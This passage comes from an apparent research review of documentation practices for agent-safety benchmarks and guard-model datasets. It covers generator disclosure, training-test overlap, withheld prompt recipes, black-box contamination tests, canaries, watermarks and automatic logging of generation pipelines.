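Chen and colleagues write that "frontier LLMs" proposed some of their scenarios and cite three sources, two of which they also cite for the GPT and Claude models they test. One of those models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was the safest of the 13 agents, with an average safe rate of 78.9% across domains, compared with 67.8% for GPT-5.1 in second place. Nothing suggests that authorship explains the lead, and the experiment by von Arx and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models that had built a test. Even so, papers should name the models that helped write their questions so that readers don't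 have to infer them from citations.

The same paper documents its judge far better than its generator. DeepSeek-R1 labels each agent's behavior as safe or unsafe, and two people checked 216 of the trajectories without seeing its labels. They agreed with each other on 210, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them on 202 of those. This suggests that the team cared about measurement but did not consider the generator part of it.

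### Who measures overlap

A team that builds only a benchmark has no training pool of its own to compare it with, so the blank overlap entries for Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are less serious than a blank entry for a team that trained a guard model. A fairer comparison covers six papers whose authors had both a training set and a test set.

*StepGuard*, *ToolSafe* and *AgentDrift* measure the overlap between training and test data. *AgentDoG* and *ATBench* assert some separation between the two, and *JANUS* reports no check.

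Three out of six is better than zero out of 13 companies, but the companies' task is harder. A guard's developers can search several thousand safety examples in an afternoon. A company that trains on much of the public web has far more data to search and reports scores on many more benchmarks. The safety teams' measurements also leave out whatever the base model learned before safety training.

The most informative overlap statement comes from a paper outside the sample. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a guard model that detects malicious prompts, and its developers report the overlap separately for each benchmark:

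| Benchmark | Test items that overlap with the training data |
|---|---|
| Russian prompt-injection set | 27.1% |
| Aegis-2.0 | 21.3% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.42% |
| S-Eval, base-risk split | 0.40% |

Given these figures, the guard's results on Aegis-2.0 should carry less weight or be reported again without the affected items, while overlap of this kind could hardly change its result on S-Eval. The developers also distinguish exact copies from looser matches. Of the 1,964 prompts in Aegis-2.0, 176 match training text word for word and contain more than greetings or filler.

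The entry also explains why overlap remains. The filter used on the largest part of the training data removed exact copies but only flagged near matches, because a stricter rule would have removed too many harmless Russian examples on the same topics as the attacks. The developers warn that their search misses translations because it compares words within one language.

### Why fields go missing

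Authors tend to fill in what a form, a conference or a reviewer asks for. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers they examined, and they attribute every zero to "a field the template did not call for". *HINTBench*, for example, has a statement on data provenance in its ethics section, where authors usually discuss personal data. The statement deals mainly with 60 trajectories that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from audits of real office agents. They write that they removed identifying details and released no internal logs. The statement does not describe the provenance of the other 536 trajectories, which a language model wrote.

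An appendix to the same paper discloses that language models helped write code and polish sentences. Many conferences now request this kind of statement. However, the main text never identifies the model that wrote 90% of the dataset.

Authors also document the features used to compare benchmarks. Chen and colleagues compare their benchmark with twelve others in a table that covers the number of risk categories, the number of examples, and five features of the test, such as long tasks. The table has no column for the generator, the origin of the tools, or overlap with training data. Authors may use such tables to show that a benchmark is new, which would help explain why all five papers in the sample define their taxonomies carefully.

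But asking for a disclosure on a form does not always produce one. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index prepared their own reports. They were told to address all 100 items and had at least four weeks to do so, and none disclosed overlap. Zhang and colleagues had slightly more success when they contacted the developers that had failed their audit, and obtained new information about three models.

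Closed training data explains some of these blanks better than others. Seven of the 13 agents that Chen and colleagues tested are proprietary, so the team could not have measured overlap with those agents' training data. It could still have entered "unknown" and given the reason, as Angulo and colleagues recommend. The explanation is weaker for IBM and for the 14 open releases, and it doesn't apply to a team that trained a guard on its own data and tested it on its own benchmark.

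Some developers may also prefer not to know about problems in their data, or not to disclose them. A team that reports 21% overlap gives critics a reason to discount its score, which it could avoid by reporting nothing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect a similar motive behind the missing cost figures, since a high cost makes a result less impressive, but they call this speculation.

Page limits explain missing detail better than they explain a missing model name, which adds only a word or two to the description of the pipeline. Angulo and colleagues point out that a system card may cover dozens of evaluations in a limited space, leaving little room to describe each one. Long prompts also belong in an appendix or a repository.

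Disclosures are also easy to miss when they are spread across several places. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, the repository contained more relevant detail than the paper for OSWorld and MLE-bench, while the paper contained more for Mind2Web. An audit of papers alone will therefore mark some disclosures as missing when they appear elsewhere. The same is true of the "not in main text" entries above.

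Moghadasi and Ghaderi would rather have software record the facts than rely on stricter reviewers. They added about 30 lines of code to each of two existing agent programs to save a structured record at the end of every run. A generation pipeline could do the same each time it calls a model. This would help when a team forgets details, but not when it chooses to withhold them.

Documentation can also disappear between releases. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases from ten model families. The later release met fewer requirements in 11 pairs, more in six and the same number in seven. A release can stop meeting some requirements even when the total stays the same. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both met 17 of 24 requirements, but OLMo 3 had gained three and lost three. Islam and Zaman credited earlier documentation only if the later release made clear that it still applied.

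Agent safety datasets have the same problem. *ATBench*, for example, gives no assurance about separate tools. The word "unchanged" is also ambiguous when applied to the engine behind ATBench-Claw and ATBench-Codex. It could mean that Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote the new trajectories too, or only that the same code ran with another model. The lab could settle this by stating, for each of the six disclosures, whether the earlier entry still applies.

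## Withheld recipes, unverifiable statements and checks from outside

Some blanks in a dataset's documentation are deliberate because the missing details could be misused. A pipeline that writes convincing attacks on agents is useful to attackers, and a developer who has a test's prompts can mass-produce similar examples to train a model on. Readers also have to take many entries on trust because they cannot inspect a closed model's training data, and a careless author can fill in any form badly.

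### Reasons to keep a recipe private

AgentDrift withholds its prompts and scripts because of the risk of misuse. Withholding prompts protects less than it seems to once the records are public, because anyone can show a language model a few of AgentDrift's planted instructions and ask for more. The case for withholding is stronger for a pipeline that searches for attacks on current models, because it can keep producing new attacks after developers have trained against the published records.

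The worry that developers will train on the recipe applies mainly to tests. A team can publish the recipe for its training pool without inflating anyone's test scores, unless its test came from the same pipeline.

The easiest compromise is an outline that gives the number of prompts, the labels each one serves and the contents of its worked example, but leaves out the wording. Readers of AgentDrift's outline could suspect that its categories might differ in wording, but they couldn't tell how.

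A team can also publish a cryptographic hash of its prompts. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always produces the same string, any change produces a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the text from the string. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash in place of the system prompt in their form for documenting agent runs. A team that publishes its hash before testing any models cannot secretly rewrite the prompts afterwards, because an auditor who later receives the prompt file can check whether it matches the hash. The hash does not prove that the pipeline used that file.

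Hashes are also nearly useless for comparing two pipelines, because prompts that differ by one comma have unrelated hashes. Teams could hash each worked example and tool definition separately, so that identical entries would have the same hash. But then anyone could uncover a short entry by hashing guesses until one matched. Adding a secret random string before hashing prevents this, but it also stops the two teams' hashes from matching.

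Judging how similar the two sets of prompts are requires reading both, but a trusted third party can do this. Zhang and colleagues, who call on developers to report overlap, similarly argue that unless a trustworthy outsider sees a private test set, everyone depends on one organization's view of its quality. An auditor could report that two pipelines share a worked example without publishing the example. Both teams would have to consent, and the public would get the conclusion without the evidence, so this approach makes most sense for the parts of a recipe that are actually dangerous.

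### Publishing the recipe and drawing fresh items

Publishing the whole recipe and generating new test items for each evaluation does not help against a developer who runs the same generator, although it looks like the most open solution and Angulo and colleagues count it among the remedies for distributional contamination. A new draw of 400 records prevents a model from relying on answers memorized from last year's 400, but the developer can generate 40,000 records and train on the same patterns that appear in every new draw.

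Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR results show how large the effect can be. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which masked, altered or noisy versions of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain. Rewording test items therefore offers little protection on its own.

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, built a working system of this kind. It regenerates tests of safety, privacy, hallucination and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). The tests are for chat models, not agents, but the safety pipeline would look familiar to anyone who builds agent data:

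1. A language model proposes topics, retrieves source material about real harms and writes harmful requests based on it.
2. Automatic checks remove requests that are off topic, badly written or wrongly labeled.
3. Three small models answer the remaining requests, and their results guide the difficulty of the next round.
4. A separate panel of models answers all the candidates, and the final selection favors requests on which they disagree. If a share p of the panel responds safely, a request earns p(1 − p), which is highest when half do.

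Deniz and colleagues ran the pipeline three times and compared the resulting rankings. On average, two runs put about 97% of model pairs in the same order for safety and 87% for hallucination, so the regenerated tests are consistent enough to use. But this consistency doesn't show whether a model was trained on the pipeline's output. Because all the runs share a design, such a model would have an advantage in every run and keep its inflated rank.

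They also replaced the three small models with stronger ones, and the safety ranking barely changed. That is good evidence that the choice of steering models matters little. They report no similar test for the model that wrote the requests, which they call only "the agent LLM" in the main text.

A model can score lower on fresh items for reasons other than leakage. GPT-4o had a safety score of 97.3% on an established set of fixed tests and 68.0% on the generated requests, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. The two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.02. Deniz and colleagues found that this came from the mix of tests in the fixed score. It averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two of whether its output contains harmful language, and models that do well on one group tend to do badly on the other. With only the seven refusal tests, the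 correlation was 0.67. The pipeline also selects difficult requests, so many models would score lower even if none had seen the fixed tests.

A benchmark's creators could reduce the tension by publishing one recipe in full and keeping a second private. The private recipe would use a different generator, different worked examples and a taxonomy from another group. Testing models released before publication would show how much harder one set is than the other. If a later model did unusually well only on the set made from the published recipe, the likely reason would be familiarity with that recipe. This approach would double the work, and progress over time would still be hard to interpret, a problem that Zhang and colleagues see in any test that changes regularly.

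### Questioning a closed model

Anyone can search for near-duplicates and count shared tools when the training pool and the test are both public, as Zheng and colleagues did for StepGen. If the pool is closed, an outsider can only query the model.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box contamination test, which needs only the model's output. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document from the dataset and records whether it predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) correctly. The auditor then repeats the test with excerpts from three similar documents placed before the text. The excerpts usually improve the prediction if the text is new to the model, but tend to interfere with recall if the model has memorized it.

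The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. For one patent in a small open model's training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. For a newer patent that was not in the training data, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09. Predictions change at only about one position in ten, so the method tests only 16 promising positions per document. With 100 documents and two questions per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 calls.

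On 11 open models with known training data, the method worked well for whole datasets. Its AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for three earlier black-box methods. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 89% of the datasets used in training. It did less well on single documents, with an AUROC of 0.74 in a test on seven models.

Even with a 5% false positive rate, many of the datasets the test flags could be false positives. Suppose an auditor checks 100 datasets and a model has trained on 10 of them. The test would flag about 9 of those 10 and 4 or 5 of the other 90, so about a third of the flagged datasets would be false positives.

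The method failed to give clear results on commercial and frontier models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Results from Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly distinguish datasets that were probably in their training data from texts written in 2026. Lau and colleagues also point out that strong models already predict common text so well that few predictions can change. The method requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow.

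Agent safety data would probably be even harder to detect. The main experiments look for text from pretraining, but safety examples usually enter training later. Agents often learn through reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and receives rewards. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that detectors based on the probability a model assigns to a text become unreliable for that stage. A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" also provides no text to examine.

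### Why membership inference falls short of proof

A membership inference attack tests whether a model was trained on a particular piece of data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no such attack can prove this for a large commercial model. A convincing accusation needs a known false positive rate, which is the chance that the attack would flag the data even if the model had never trained on it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the data, and outsiders have neither the rest of the training set nor the money.

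Researchers have tried to estimate the rate in other ways, each with a flaw:

- **Compare with newer texts.** The newer texts differ in topic and style, so a model may find the older ones easier without having trained on them. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own comparison.
- **Compare texts from just before and just after the training cutoff.** These are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source much earlier, and the method cannot test older data.
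- **Compare a published text with unpublished alternatives.** Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random and could have picked Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still find "Harry Potter" more likely, because it had read reviews and encyclopedia articles about them.

The makers of synthetic data can avoid part of the last problem by generating 2,000 records, publishing a random 1,000 and keeping the rest private, so that the two halves differ only by chance. Other people may still paraphrase or convert the published half, and a model may learn from their versions. That could lead to a false accusation in a copyright case, but it is still contamination, so comparing the halves remains useful for judging a test score.

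It cannot detect a shared pipeline, however. A model trained on other output from the same pipeline would be equally familiar with both halves.

The method that Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend first is to plant a random string, called a canary, before releasing the data. If the creator picks the string at random from a set X, and the model ranks it among the k most likely members of that set, the false positive rate is at most

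k / |X|

where |X| is the number of strings in the set. The altered invoice offers a natural place for one. Its creator could draw the new account number at random from 10,000 candidates. If a model then ranked the real number among its top 100, the chance of this happening without any exposure would be at most 100/10,000, or 1%. The auditor needs the model's probabilities, which many providers hide, and a developer who masks account numbers before training would remove the canary.

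Two other methods of detecting training on a dataset are sound in principle. One is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. The other is to watermark the text by slightly favoring certain words, chosen with a secret key, when generating it. Watermark detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. Unlike most methods, a watermark could also reveal training on new records from the same pipeline, provided the pipeline's owner had watermarked all its output. It would not reveal training on records that a developer generated by running the published recipe without the watermark.

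### What only the team can supply

The table applies these limits to the six disclosures, assuming that the dataset itself is public.

| Disclosure | What outsiders can learn | What only the team can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Generator model | A resemblance to the output of known models | Version, dates, settings and the role of each model |
| Prompts | Phrases that recur across records | The text |
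| Seed taxonomy | Categories and their frequency, if the records have labels | The origin of the categories and the sampling rule |
| Filtering steps | Almost nothing, because the rejected records are gone | The filters, their order and their rejection counts |
| Tool environment | Tool names, arguments and outputs | Original identifiers of renamed tools, and what produced the outputs |
| Overlap | Shared text and tools, if the training pool is public too | Any comparison with a closed pool |

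No outside test can recover the exact prompts or filtering steps, even from a public dataset. For a closed training pool, outside tests give only occasional hints about the other four items. For instance, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a model's teacher, but it covered only three candidate generators.

Self-reported details are still useful because outsiders can check them against the data, which they cannot do with vague statements. For example, anyone could compare AgentDrift's claim about shared worlds with its published counts.

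Two laws require some disclosure of synthetic safety data, but little detail. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this to every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. For synthetic data that a provider made or commissioned, the template has fields for the type of data (such as text or images) and the models that generated it, but none for prompts, risk categories, tools or overlap with tests. Public datasets go in a separate section, where providers must name only those larger than 3% of all their public data of that type. A few thousand agent trajectories would normally be covered only by a general description. A guard model with one narrow job may not count as general-purpose. California's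 AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets and to state whether they used synthetic data generation, but it has no item for the generator's name or prompts. Readers could therefore learn from EU summaries that two datasets share a generator, but neither law requires enough detail to compare how the datasets were made.

### Automatic records

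Even careful authors make mistakes when they describe a pipeline from memory. *SSP-Bench* bases its safety requests on a public database of AI incidents in the main text, but on existing collections of prompts for attacking models in the appendix that sets out the algorithm. Deniz and colleagues may have used both, but the difference matters because developers often use such prompt collections in safety training. Saving the source of each request in the pipeline would have removed the need to rely on memory.

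The automatic records that Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose take almost no work after the initial setup, and they help the team itself reconstruct past settings. For each model call, a generation pipeline would need to record the exact model version, the date, the sampling settings, a hash of the prompt, the sampled risk categories, the original identifier of each tool, the source document, the job, and the result of each filter. The date is necessary because a provider can attach the same model name to a new version without notice.

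Automatic records are worth adopting, but they still need to be checked. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's validator catches missing fields and wrong data types but would accept a temperature of 999. A log of AgentDrift's jobs would have recorded the extra pools of fictional people, but someone would still have had to notice them. Pipelines should automatically compare planned and actual counts and stop when they differ.

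Software also cannot determine where a downloaded tool collection originally came from, and a dishonest team can edit its log. Publishing a hash of the log on the day the data is generated would expose later changes, but not entries that were false from the start.

Benchmark maintainers could make such records standard without waiting for conferences or regulators. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards accept a record with each score and show which of its fields are filled in. For guard models, a maintainer could add a field listing the pipelines that produced the training data and mark every score where one of those pipelines also produced the test.
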